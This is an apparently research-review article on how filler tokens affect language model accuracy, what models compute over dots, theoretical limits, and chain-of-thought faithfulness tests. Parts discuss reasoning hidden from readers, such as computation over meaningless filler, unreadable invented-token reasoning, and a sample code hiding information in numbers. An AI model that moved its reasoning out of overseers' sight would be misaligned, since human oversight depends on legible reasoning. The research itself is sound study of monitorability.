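Filler did the most harm to Gemini 3 Pro on arithmetic, cutting its accuracy from 53.2% to 31.8%. The model can use extra positions, since repeating the problem raised its accuracy on the same problems to 68.3% and filler helped it on competition math. Greenblatt does not explain the drop. Perhaps the model mixes up the numbers in the counting filler with those in the problem, but a related model, Gemini 3 Flash, later gained more than ten points on similar arithmetic with counting filler.

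GPT-4 did not improve here, although it had improved on GSM8K in the Redwood replication. The two results do not strictly conflict, because the tests used different problems and GPT-4 wrote its own filler in the earlier one.

Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, was the earliest model with a measurable benefit. Five copies of the problem raised its accuracy from 19.2% to 21.9%. The p-value is 0.016, which is weak evidence because Greenblatt tested about twenty models. The evidence is stronger for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a few months later, whose accuracy rose from 20.9% to 26.1%. Greenblatt tested both models only with repeats, so the results do not show when models began to benefit from meaningless filler.

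The distinction matters because a repeated problem is not meaningless text. When the model first processes the opening words of a problem, it cannot yet take the question at the end into account, but in the second copy it can. Repeats may therefore help the model read the problem better, and the weaker models' results in the table are consistent with this. On competition math, Qwen3-235B gained 4.2 points from repeats but only 1.1 from filler, and the gain from filler could easily be chance. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4 gained similar amounts from both methods, which suggests that rereading was not essential for them.

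Greenblatt also converted the gains from repeats into no-CoT time horizons. Once a model is capable enough to benefit, repeats lengthen its horizon by about 0.4 doublings, or a factor of 1.3. But both sets of problems involve a lot of arithmetic, and Greenblatt points out that extra tokens might help only with arithmetic. They do help on word problems where a human would find the arithmetic easy, but arithmetic may still be what limits a model that has to answer immediately.

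### What share of the benefit comes from filler?

Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, so all three contrasts can be calculated:

- Whole effect of reasoning: 90.6 − 45.2 = 45.4 points
- Effect of filler: 51.0 − 45.2 = 5.8 points
- Remainder: 90.6 − 51.0 = 39.6 points

Filler therefore accounts for 5.8 of the 45.4 points, or about 13%. The p-value implies a 95% interval for the filler effect of roughly 3.5 to 8 points, or about 8% to 18% of the total. The remaining 87% or so depends on something in the actual reasoning that the counting lacks.

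Counting to 300 as filler takes very roughly 600 tokens, while the reasoning could run to 12,000, so the 13% may understate how much extra positions can help. Counting to 3,000, which takes thousands of tokens, gave slightly worse results than counting to 300. That makes an understatement less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a very long count is strange text, and the harm from its strangeness could cancel out a benefit from the extra positions.

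A better test would give each problem as many filler tokens as the model used when it reasoned about that problem. Models tend to write more on harder problems, but Greenblatt used the same length of filler for every problem. Even matched filler would not show how well the model could do with the same number of tokens of more natural text.

If filler had supplied the same 13% of the benefit in Lanham and colleagues' experiment, accuracy would have risen by about 2 points on AQuA and by less than 1 point on the other tasks. Such small changes would be easy to miss, so that experiment alone cannot show that the older model differed from Opus 4.5. Wei and colleagues' letter task gives stronger evidence of a difference, because the same share would have produced a gain of about 9 points there, and dots added only 1.4. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also gained nothing on the same problems where Opus 4.5 gained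 5.8 points. Something therefore probably changed between the older models and the newer ones.

### Seventeen kinds of filler

Greenblatt compared only three kinds of filler, and only on Opus 4.5. In July 2026, Baherwani and colleagues tested 17, including counting, digits of pi, random numbers, Fibonacci numbers, animals, US states and the word "pause" repeated. They cut each sequence to about the same number of tokens and used the same sequence for every problem, so that even the random numbers couldn't carry information about the answer. They also placed the filler in the model's reply, just before "Answer:", whereas Greenblatt put it in the user's message.

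The models had to multiply two four-digit numbers, evaluate arithmetic expressions like Greenblatt's, or count the variables that a short piece of code assigns. Each task had 1,000 problems.

The best filler for Qwen3-235B on multiplication depended on how many example problems came before the question. Random numbers and digits of pi lowered its accuracy when there were no examples. They were among the most helpful fillers when there were ten examples, each showing the filler followed by the correct answer, while the fillers that had worked best without examples did badly.

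The examples also made the choice of filler matter less. With 100 filler tokens and no examples, the average gain was 0.9 points, but the standard deviation across the 17 types was 5.2 points. With ten examples, the average was about the same and the standard deviation fell to 1.2. This may be because examples help a model distinguish the end of the random numbers from the start of its answer. Baherwani and colleagues do not test this explanation, but they conclude that filler and context act jointly.

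The rankings were different for other models and tasks. Counting was the best filler for Opus 4.5, but with ten examples it made no difference for Qwen3-235B on multiplication. Random tokens helped Opus 4.5 with arithmetic but not with multiplication. Overall, Opus 4.5 was much less sensitive to the type of filler, since almost every type helped it and none lowered its accuracy. On the code task, all 17 types helped Qwen3-235B, while Opus 4.5 and most of the other models did too well without filler for a gain to show.

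To compare models, the team used ten examples and, as filler text, the numbers from 1 to 100, which take about 200 tokens. Asterisks mark models whose interfaces do not allow prefilling.

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Change with filler | Multiplication, no filler | Change with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7% | +30.0 | 65.7% | +7.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | +11.2 | 71.8% | +10.0 |
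| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | +10.7 | 96.0% | +1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | +8.7 | 61.0% | +4.8 |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2% | +3.0 | 33.2% | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8% | +0.1 | 98.5% | +1.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | −1.8 | 70.6% | +7.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | +0.6 | 77.0% | +5.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4% | +0.2 | 31.5% | +4.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | −0.6 | 92.0% | +3.1 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | +1.5 | 42.2% | −3.0 |
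| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% | −2.9 | 99.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | −1.3 | 69.6% | −0.4 |

Changes of two or three points in either direction may be noise. The result for Opus 4.5 on arithmetic is close to Greenblatt's (+11.2 against +11.9), which is reassuring because the two experiments used different problems and put the filler in different places. None of the open-weight models clearly improved on arithmetic, but several did on multiplication. Without filler, most of them were already more accurate on multiplication than on arithmetic, so a model may need some ability at a task before extra positions can help. GPT-5.5 gets nearly everything right without filler, so its scores are weak evidence of whether filler could help it.

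### A gain of 30 points that is not real

The largest number in the table, +30.0 for Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is probably mostly an artifact. Without prefilling, the experimenters could not force the model to answer directly. When they prompted it to write counting filler, it wrote reasoning in about 90% of its replies. They discarded those replies and calculated accuracy from the remaining 10% or so.

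Discarding replies that contain reasoning inflates the score if the model tends to reason on the problems it finds hard. Suppose a model can solve 50 out of 100 problems without reasoning, and it writes out its reasoning on 40 of the other 50. Discarding those 40 replies leaves 60 problems, of which the model solves 50. Its measured accuracy is then 83%, although its true accuracy without reasoning is 50%.

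Baherwani and colleagues could estimate the size of the error for Opus 4.5 because they were able to test it in two setups. In one, it wrote reasoning in 61% of its replies, and its accuracy on the remaining arithmetic problems was 67.4%. In the other, which almost entirely prevented reasoning, its accuracy was 57% to 58%. They warn that the results for all three models with an asterisk may contain such errors.

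The same problem can arise whenever a model writes its own filler. Brauer and colleagues gave Kimi K2.5 example problems and told it not to reason in words, and it produced the filler correctly in 71% of attempts. On those attempts, writing 25 numbers raised its accuracy on systems of equations from 28.7% to 45.8%. The exact size of this gain is somewhat uncertain because the other attempts were excluded. But Opus 4.5 did at least as well on multiplication when it wrote the word "pause" itself (82.0%) as when the experimenters supplied it (80.7%), so the effect does not seem to depend on who writes the filler.

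### Attempts to train the ability

Training might pass the ability to use filler from models that have it to models that don't. Baherwani and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-235B in two ways. One was supervised fine-tuning, in which they trained the model to imitate filler sequences that Opus 4.5 had written before its answers. They varied the type of filler, which parts of the reply the model learned from, and whether the training data included problems Opus 4.5 had failed. Qwen3-235B became more accurate in every version, but it was just as accurate without filler as with it.

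This failure makes sense if the benefit comes from computation inside Opus 4.5. The filler looks the same for every problem, so learning to copy it teaches a model nothing about what Opus 4.5 computed while processing it.

Reinforcement learning does not have this limitation, because it rewards correct answers without prescribing how the model reaches them. The team let Qwen3-235B generate its own filler and rewarded it only for correct products. Within about 30 training steps, the filler consisted mainly of fruits, colors and the NATO alphabet. The model's accuracy without filler or examples rose from 42.0% to 66.5% over 114 steps, so it learned to multiply better.

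But the model did not learn to benefit from filler. After training, it scored 73.2% on 10,000 test problems without filler, 73.6% with random numbers supplied by the experimenters, and 73.3% with random numbers it wrote itself. These differences are well within what chance would produce.

The negative result comes from one model and two arithmetic tasks, and longer training might produce a different result. It is consistent with the earlier finding that pause tokens worked best when models were trained with them from pretraining onward. It doesn't explain how Opus 4.5 and the Gemini models came to use filler.

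### Could the filler be just a cue?

So far the results show that filler can raise accuracy, but not that models use the extra positions to work on the problem. Greenblatt's prompt tells the model that it has extra space to process the problem, and this alone might make a model answer more carefully. The filler could also help just by changing the format.

A reader of Greenblatt's post raised the first possibility, and Greenblatt tested it by changing the prompt for Opus 4.5. When the prompt announced filler but none followed, accuracy on competition math was 45.8%, about the same as the 45.2% with neither filler nor any mention of it. With filler that the prompt did not explain, accuracy was 50.4%. Calling the numbers "distractor tokens" gave 51.1%, the same as the usual wording. So the improvement on this model requires the filler itself, and the announcement has little or no effect. Baherwani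 and colleagues likewise found that removing the hint about filler made little difference to Opus 4.5.

The filler might still act as a cue without any announcement. Putting it before the question helps test this, because positions there cannot receive information from later text and so cannot hold any work on the question. If filler helps by giving the model room to work, it should fail there. For Opus 4.5, repeating the word "pause" after the question added 8.9 points on multiplication and 6.7 on arithmetic. Repeating it before the question added 1.6 points on multiplication and subtracted 1.6 on arithmetic. Brauer and colleagues also found no gain from filler before the question. These results count against a general cue, such as the impression that the prompt calls for care, but a cue that works only right before the answer would produce the same pattern.

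The effect of scrambling the filler is harder to interpret. Brauer and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 to recall a fact, such as the age at which Mozart died, and add a number to it. Filler made of dots, counting or the alphabet raised accuracy from 54% to about 72%. Scrambling the counting or the alphabet lowered accuracy by about 10 points, though it was still higher than with no filler. If only the number of positions mattered, the order should make no difference. Brauer and colleagues conclude that filler works as long as it does not disrupt the model. But random numbers were among the best fillers for Qwen3-235B on multiplication with ten examples, so disorder is not always harmful.

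Filler most clearly disrupted Qwen3.5-397B, whose answer format broke down with word lists, as described earlier. When Baherwani and colleagues ran the model on their own hardware, only three of the 17 fillers raised its accuracy on multiplication, by at most 1.5 points, and the word "pause" lowered it by 79 points. When they mixed animal names into a Fibonacci sequence, the outputs became extremely long once the names made up a quarter of the filler. Because filler can disrupt a model's output in these ways, a low score with filler does not show that the model cannot use extra positions.

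The blocked-attention test on Qwen3-235B showed that a gain can also come from something other than work on the problem. With no examples, counting raised the model's accuracy on multiplication from 57.3% to 60.9%, and blocking attention lowered it only to 60.7%. The experimenters did not run this test on Opus 4.5, whose gains are larger and do not depend on a lucky choice of filler. Researchers can look for the computation directly in models with public weights, and Brauer and colleagues found intermediate results of the problem at the filler positions in DeepSeek V3.

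## What does a model compute over meaningless text, and what can it not compute there?

It is easier to tell whether a model works on a problem while processing a row of dots when the problem has known intermediate results. Brauer and colleagues therefore chose four tasks in which each step produces a number or a name. They tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The table gives the models' accuracy with and without filler.

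| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | The age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Two facts added | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of a name | The last letter of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | Described below | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

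The equations use nonsense words as variables. In one problem, bec is 50, cad is 2 × bec − 21, and the question asks for 2 × cad − 29. The model has to compute 100, 79, 158 and finally 129, because it can't remember any of these values from training. It also has to ignore other variables in the list. Kimi K2 received a slightly easier version because it solved too few of the original problems for a gain to be measurable.

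With counting filler, DeepSeek V3 solved 135 of 1,500 problems that it had failed without filler. Its overall gain on two facts was small, so it must also have failed many problems that it had solved before. Filler before the question did not help on any of the tasks.

### What the dots hold

Brauer and colleagues first measured attention from the position that produces the answer. Between 70 and 90% of it goes to the instructions and the worked examples. Without filler, attention to the question peaks at 15.8% in layer 40 of DeepSeek V3. With filler, the question gets only 3 to 4% at that layer, while ten dots get 13% and a hundred dots get 18%. The dots attend to the question and to earlier dots, so information can pass from the question through the dots to the answer. But the attention measurements don't show that it does, and a hundred extra positions might draw some attention just by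 being there.

The team examined the dots with the logit lens, which converts the residual stream partway through the network into token scores as if it came from the last layer. When DeepSeek V3 added two atomic numbers over ten dots, the first number was readable at the first few dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, it had recalled both numbers but failed to add them: both were still readable, but the sum was missing.

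When the model works on the equations with no filler, the intermediate values appear one after another at the answer position in successive layers. With 25 dots, they appear in the same order through the layers but are spread over the dots. With written reasoning, each value becomes readable just before the model writes it. The computation over dots therefore looks more like the model's usual single pass, stretched over more positions, than like silent step-by-step writing. Brauer and colleagues base this on a visual comparison for one task and do not claim that the two processes use different algorithms.

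They also tested whether someone who doesn't know the intermediate values could recover them. They applied the logit lens at every dot in the upper half of the network and subtracted the average over all problems to remove tokens that always score high. They then added up the scores and gave the top 50 tokens to a second language model, which guessed what the first was computing. The second model wasn't given the question or the answer. On problems that the first model had solved, the second model's top two guesses contained the right values 82 to 94% of the time, depending on the task and model. When it was given the token list from a different problem, it was right about 1% of the time.

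Some of this success comes from the guesser's own inference. One token list had the Chinese word for boron at the top, then "Neptune", with the numbers 93 and 5 further down. Anyone who knows that boron is element 5 and neptunium is element 93 could name both numbers from the words alone. When the team replaced the correct numbers in DeepSeek V3's lists with random ones, the guesser still named both correct numbers in 39% of cases. The equations contain no such hints. On those, the guesser did no better than a simple check of the two highest-scoring numbers, which found the value of the queried variable (79 in the example) 82% of the time.

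### Moving the dots from one problem to another

A value can be readable at a position without influencing the answer. Brauer and colleagues tested for influence with a KV-cache transplant, a form of activation patching (copying internal activations from one run into another).

Suppose the target problem asks for Mozart's age at death plus 93 (128), and the donor problem asks for the atomic number of silicon plus 93 (107). The experimenter runs the model on the donor problem and saves the keys and values at the dots. In the target run, the experimenter keeps the question about Mozart but replaces the keys and values at the dots with the saved ones. If those keys and values carried no information about the problem, the replacement would make no difference, because the dots themselves are the same in both runs.

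In DeepSeek V3, it raised the donor's answer from about 96th to about 11th place in the model's ranking of likely next tokens, across 500 pairs of problems with 100 dots each. The ranking covers a vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens. The model gave the donor's answer outright in 13% of all cases, and in 22% of those where it had solved the donor problem but failed the target problem.

This also holds for equations, not only for recalled facts. On 409 pairs of problems with the same arithmetic but a different intermediate value, the transplant raised the donor's answer from about 236th to about 15th place. It changed the model's answer in 35% of cases, but only 6% of the answers matched the donor's, so most of the changes disrupted the original computation without replacing it. This is unsurprising because the target question is still in the prompt, and the answer position can read from it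 directly.

In the task with two atomic numbers and 50 dots, the filler positions where a number was readable with the logit lens were also the ones that most affected the answer. The first number was readable at 12 of the 53 filler positions. Transplanting only those 12 moved the donor's answer up 65 places, almost as far as transplanting all 53 (70 places). Transplanting the other 41 moved it up 12 places. The result was similar for the second number.

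These experiments establish that DeepSeek V3 uses information stored at the dot positions, but they don't fully establish that this explains the gain in accuracy. Without filler, the answer position attends directly to the question, and the model still solves many of the problems. Filler may only shift work the model would have done anyway to the dot positions, and accuracy may rise for some other reason. A direct test would be to block the dots' attention to the question and see whether the gain disappears.

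### A gain that does not need the question

Baherwani and colleagues ran that test on Qwen3-235B, and the model's small gain on multiplication persisted. In further runs with a lower baseline of about 42%, the gain was 5 to 9 points and persisted under every block the team tried. With 1,000 problems per run, the differences between blocks are small enough to be noise.

Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, offer a possible mechanism by which positions that contain nothing about the question can help. They put long rows of slashes before the question and tested six models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by 0.3 to 2.6 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and by 0.2 to 5.2 points on the 2024 AIME. The AIME gains are less impressive than they look because the exam's two papers contain only 30 problems in total. A model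 with 1.5 billion parameters scored 64% on MATH-500, which it could hardly have done without writing out its working, so the slashes probably helped in addition to written reasoning.

Shi and colleagues trace the effect to the first layer. The attention weights at each position have to add up to one, so the slashes take a small share away from the real text. Because the slashes are all alike, they also contribute nearly the same vector everywhere. The new attention output at a word of the question is then roughly

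new output = λ × old output + b

where λ is a little below one and b is nearly constant. This small shift changes the numbers inside the layer's MLP, the small network that works on one position at a time. Fewer of them stay close to zero and more become large, which Shi and colleagues believe strengthens the signal from digits and operators. To test this, they removed the slashes and pushed the near-zero values outward directly. Accuracy improved by a similar amount, with no extra tokens for the model to compute over.

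This mechanism could explain the gain in Qwen3-235B when its filler was cut off from the question, but it fits DeepSeek V3's results poorly. Filler before the question does nothing for DeepSeek V3, although slashes there help Shi and colleagues' models. A slight shift in the first layer also seems unlikely to double a model's accuracy on systems of equations.

The choice of model cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-235B behaves differently on another task. When it counts the variables in a piece of code, a list of animals helps it a lot and Fibonacci numbers help only a little. Baherwani and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the correct answer from the average activation across the filler positions. At layer 75, the probe was right 70% of the time with animals and 55% with Fibonacci numbers, compared with 20% for random guessing. The activations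 thus contain more information about the answer when the filler is more helpful, though the probe results don't establish that the model uses this information.

The team then patched between the two fillers by running the model with Fibonacci numbers but, at one layer, replacing the residual stream at every filler position with the one from a run with animals. In the table, 100% means the patched model did as well as with animals, and 0% means it did only as well as with Fibonacci numbers.

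| Layer patched | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 20 | 111% |
| 30 | 114% |
| 40 | 79% |
| 50 | 54% |
| 60 | 40% |
| 70 | −13% |
| 80 | −7% |
| 90 | −6% |

Patching at any of the tested layers from 0 to 30 recovered more than 90% of the gap, and Baherwani and colleagues conclude that early layers establish the benefit. But at layer 0, the residual stream contains little besides the token itself. Patching there is almost the same as replacing the Fibonacci numbers with animals in the text, so recovery should be nearly full wherever the useful computation happens. The decline after layer 30 is more informative. Patching at layer 70 is too late, which suggests that later positions take in the information they use from the filler between about layers 30 and 70 of the model's 94 layers.

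The useful signal was also spread over many positions, since patching a single one had no effect. Order mattered too. Putting 50 tokens of animals before 50 tokens of Fibonacci numbers kept most of the benefit, but the reverse order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone.

So filler probably helps in at least two ways, and the task has some influence on which one dominates. How much the model affects this is still unknown, because the two teams ran different tests. Brauer and colleagues did not cut the dots off from the question in DeepSeek V3, and Baherwani and colleagues did not transplant filler between problems in Qwen3-235B.

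### More room but no more steps

Even when a model does useful computation at the dots, what it can compute there is limited. The experimenter fixes the filler in advance, so the next token is another dot whatever the model computes, and nothing from the top layer returns to the bottom.

In an idealized example of what this rules out, a prompt lists 20 letters, each with an arrow to another letter, such as A→F and F→C. The task is to find the letter reached by following ten arrows from A. The model has four layers, and each layer can do one lookup, in which a position that holds a letter finds that letter's arrow and picks up the letter it points to.

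Without filler, the answer position holds F after layer 1, C after layer 2 and the fourth stop after layer 4, the last layer, which leaves it six steps short. Adding 100 dots that each follow the arrows in the same way doesn't help, because every dot also starts at layer 1 and ends at the fourth stop. Reading from one another doesn't help either, because in layer 3 a dot can only read what another dot held after layer 2, which is the second stop, and it already has that.

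If the model is allowed to write, it reaches the fourth stop in its first pass and writes that letter into the text. The second pass starts from this letter at layer 1 and reaches the eighth stop, and the third reaches the tenth. The blog post *Filler tokens don’t allow sequential reasoning* describes filler as making a model's layers larger and a chain of thought as adding layers.

Larger layers can still reduce the number of steps needed to follow a chain if the dots divide up the work. Different dots can start at different letters, instead of all starting at A. After layer 1, each dot holds the letter one arrow away from its own. In layer 2, a dot for A, which holds F, reads from a dot for F and gets the letter two arrows from A. The other dots do the same at once, so their reach doubles with each layer, from one arrow to two, four and eight. Each letter needs several dots because a dot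 can only read from earlier ones. Four layers now reach the eighth stop, twice as far as before but still short of the tenth.

With enough dots, even ten steps would fit. The model could use one dot for every possible route of ten stops, and each dot could check all the steps of its route at once. With 20 letters, this takes 20¹⁰ dots, or about ten trillion. Extra width can replace depth in principle, but the number of dots needed quickly becomes impractical.

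The improvement on systems of equations therefore does not show that dots let DeepSeek V3 reason for more steps. Getting from 50 to 129 takes four steps, and the model has about 60 layers. It already solved 31% of the problems without filler, so it had enough layers for at least some of them. A comment on the blog post suggests how width could still help with such problems. If the model can share a step's work among many dots and finish it in three layers instead of more, it has more layers left for the other steps. A task that looks serial can benefit from filler in this way as long as its shortest possible chain of steps fits into the network.

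### Teaching a small model to use dots

Pfau and colleagues showed in 2024 that a transformer can learn to compute over dots. They trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters from scratch on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model sees a list of numbers and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries and counting 10 as 0. In the list 15, 75, 22, 13, for example, the last three numbers qualify because their first digits add up to 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and their second digits to 5 + 2 + 3 = 10.

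This puzzle suits dots because its parts don't depend on one another. Each dot can add one pair of numbers, and in the next layer it can look for a third number that completes the sum. The answer position then only needs to check whether any dot found one. With lists of six numbers, the model could learn the task with or without dots. With 12 numbers, it reached 100% accuracy with dots but only 66% without them, which is close to chance, even though the model without dots trained for five times as many steps.

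In a second puzzle, 2SUM-Transform, the model must count the pairs of numbers that add up to zero. All the digits have been shifted by an amount given only in the last token of the input, so the model cannot start counting pairs while it reads the numbers. In the best of five training runs, accuracy was 78.7% with an immediate answer, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with a chain of thought. Filler therefore produced about 90% of the accuracy gain that a chain of thought did.

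Getting the model to learn this was harder. In the successful 3SUM runs, half of the training examples had a chain of thought in place of the dots, which listed the sums of the pairs in a fixed order. These examples gave the model a target for every intermediate result, which Pfau and colleagues call dense supervision. When they trained on dots alone, accuracy stayed at about 71% in all three runs, no better than without dots.

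They also tried a more natural chain of thought, in which later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. It checks the first digits of a triple and goes on to the next digits only if they sum to zero. In eight of nine runs, training on such examples gave no benefit on sequences with dots, and in the ninth the model barely used the dots.

Filler therefore seemed unlikely to help large models, since people's written reasoning mostly has this dependent form. Pfau and colleagues thought that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit, but that the ability would emerge if ordinary text contained enough parallel problems and suitable demonstrations. Later models do benefit, without any known training on filler. The logit-lens results for DeepSeek V3 suggest one possible reason. The model seems to spread out a computation it can already do in a single pass, so it may not need to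 learn a new algorithm, which may make this use of filler easier than 3SUM.

### What unlimited filler could do

Theorists have worked out what a transformer could compute with an unlimited amount of filler. Their answer involves TC⁰, the class of problems that networks of a certain kind can solve. These networks are built from simple voting gates, each of which takes in any number of yes-or-no signals and outputs yes if enough of them are yes. The signals pass through a fixed number of rounds of gates, however long the input is. The number of gates may grow with the input length n, but no faster than a polynomial such as n² or n³.

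Adding or multiplying two long numbers is in TC⁰, because the gates can do the many small parts of the work at the same time. Deciding whether a path connects two points in a large network is most likely not in TC⁰, and neither is working out the result of many shuffles in a row. Both seem to need more dependent steps as the input grows, though the proof that no shortcut exists rests on unproven conjectures.

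A transformer with a fixed number of layers also works in a fixed number of rounds, and earlier proofs placed it within TC⁰. Pfau and colleagues point out that this remains true with filler, as long as the amount of filler is polynomial in n. The equivalent network of gates grows, but its size stays polynomial and it needs no more rounds. In a chain of thought, however, each written token starts a new pass, so with enough tokens a transformer can solve problems outside TC⁰.

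Filler can still make a difference within TC⁰. Pfau and colleagues describe the problems where it should help by their quantifier depth, the number of nested "there is" or "for every" statements needed to define the problem. 3SUM has a depth of three, because its definition is that there is a first number, a second number and a third number whose sum is zero. Attention compares positions two at a time, so a depth above two is hard for a single pass. With n input positions and n^k filler tokens, a model can assign one token to every combination of k positions and check all the combinations in parallel. For 12 numbers and a depth of three, this would take 12³, or 1,728, tokens, although adding pairs first reduces the number to about 12², or 144.

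Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that an idealized transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰ when the amount of filler grows polynomially with input length. Previously, it was known only that such a transformer could solve no problems outside TC⁰. Their construction again uses one token per combination. Each token stores whether a statement is true for its combination, and each layer builds longer statements out of shorter ones.

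In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) asked whether the filler is necessary. The answer depends on how precisely the model stores its numbers. If the precision stays fixed as inputs get longer, the model can solve every problem in AC⁰, a smaller class whose gates can compute only "and", "or" and "not", but without filler it can provably solve only some of them. If the precision grows slowly with the input, with filler the model can solve every problem in TC⁰, but no one has proved that it needs the filler to do so.

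London and Kanade also proved that, for any fixed number of layers, there are problems a fixed-precision transformer cannot solve with any polynomial amount of filler, but a deeper one can. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that the general results about filler hardly depend on the type of attention or the width of the model, so the idealizations in the earlier proofs probably don't matter much. The fixed number of layers does matter. *Looped Transformers* (2026) explains that a looped transformer avoids this limit because repeating layers adds sequential depth, while filler adds only workspace.

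These theorems concern what suitable weights could do as inputs grow without limit. They don't predict how much 300 dots will help a particular model with a particular problem, or whether training will find the right weights. For example, London and Kanade trained a two-layer transformer to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Trained only on the final answer, it never did better than chance, with or without pause tokens. They then added a training target for every pause token, such as whether the string contains at least five ones. The model with pause tokens then learned the task, while a model without them, trained with hints of its own, did no better than chance once strings reached 100 bits.

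Part of the benefit there came from having more positions that could attend to the whole input. In a model with left-to-right attention, only the last position of a string can attend to all of it. Pause tokens come after the string, so each of them can attend to every bit. Letting all positions attend in both directions also helped, but on long strings it helped less than pause tokens did. Filler after a question gives a language model the same advantage, since each dot can attend to the whole question.

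The limit on serial steps applies only when the filler doesn't depend on the problem. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) trained models to write short sequences of invented tokens before answering. These tokens have no meaning at first. During part of the training, a mask stops the answer from attending to a written solution, so information from the solution can reach the answer only through the invented tokens. On math and other tasks, the trained models performed about as well as with ordinary reasoning while using up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens. A reader can learn no more from these sequences than from a row of dots, but the model selects each token, and that selection can carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom, just as a written word does.

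## Does the answer depend on what the reasoning says?

Filler replaces all of the reasoning at once. To test whether a model uses the content of the reasoning, experimenters keep most of the text and change part of it, such as a number, the wording or the order of the sentences. If the answer changes the way the edit implies, the model was using that content. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret.

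### The tests of 2023

Lanham and colleagues ran three such tests on their 175-billion-parameter model and its eight multiple-choice tasks. The reasoning was short, four sentences on average.

In the early-answering test, the researchers cut the reasoning after each sentence and asked for the answer at that point. In the mistake test, a second model rewrote one sentence to include an error, and the first model continued from there. At least 80% of these edits produced a plausible mistake. For each task, the table gives roughly the average share of answers that changed, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). MMLU consists of exam questions in 57 subjects, TruthfulQA of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the last three tasks of school science questions.

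| Task | Reasoning cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy gain from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.44 | 0.52 | +15.3 |
| LogiQA | 0.26 | 0.31 | +1.0 |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | +3.8 |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.11 | 0.20 | +4.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 0.15 | +2.7 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.05 | 0.11 | +2.3 |
| ARC Easy | 0.02 | 0.07 | +0.8 |

The reasoning as a whole changed more than 60% of the answers on AQuA, but fewer than 10% on each of the three science tasks. On every task, mistakes changed more answers than cuts did. Part of that difference may be chance, because the model wrote a new ending each time and some answers would have changed without any mistake.

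In their third test, Lanham and colleagues used paraphrasing to check whether the model was hiding useful information in its choice of words. A model that could not see the question reworded the beginning of the reasoning, and the original model finished it. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost all tasks, which makes this kind of hiding unlikely. But a code can survive rewording. For example, the Catalan program that adds 10 to every number it writes would be just as accurate after a paraphrase, because the numbers would stay the same.

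They also compared models of different sizes by checking how often the answer was the same with and without reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems, larger models changed their answers less often, and each model changed its answers less often on easier sums. On six tasks, the 13-billion model relied on its reasoning more than any larger or smaller model did. The smaller models probably relied on reasoning less because they could hardly benefit from it at all.

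### When the model repairs the mistake

In the mistake test, the model may detect the error and correct it, so the answer stays the same even though the model used the text.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) give examples of this in *Fragile Thoughts*. One partial solution contained the line "40 − 7 = 89". Google's Gemini 3 Flash recalculated the amount as 33, wrote that the 89 was a typo and got the right total. Mistral Large wrote that it would review the solution and correct any mistakes, then recalculated everything and also got the right total, without mentioning the 89. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, received a different problem in which 42 + 14 had become 54. It halved 54 and answered 27 instead of the correct 28.

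The first two models did not change their answers, but both wrote out the correct calculation again before answering. They may well have needed that new text.

The study covers 13 models, with 100 GSM8K problems for each type of edit. An arithmetic error lowered accuracy by 58 percentage points for Ministral 3B, 56 points for Gemma 3 4B and 35 points for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5.2 lost 7 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash lost none. Stronger models will therefore seem to ignore their reasoning in a mistake test, when they may just be better at catching mistakes. This does not undermine the 2023 finding on model size, because that comparison involved no planted errors.

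Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, found that models recover from errors more often when the errors are obvious and when the context offers more evidence for the right answer. These factors had different effects on recoveries where the model openly corrected the error and those it left unexplained, which suggests the two have different mechanisms.

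Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tried to count the two separately. They took problems that a model had solved correctly, altered one step of its solution, deleted the rest and let the model continue. A second model then judged whether the first had followed the error, corrected it openly or reached the right answer without mentioning it. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B. BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

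| Dataset | Right answer, no comment | Open correction | Followed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BBH | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

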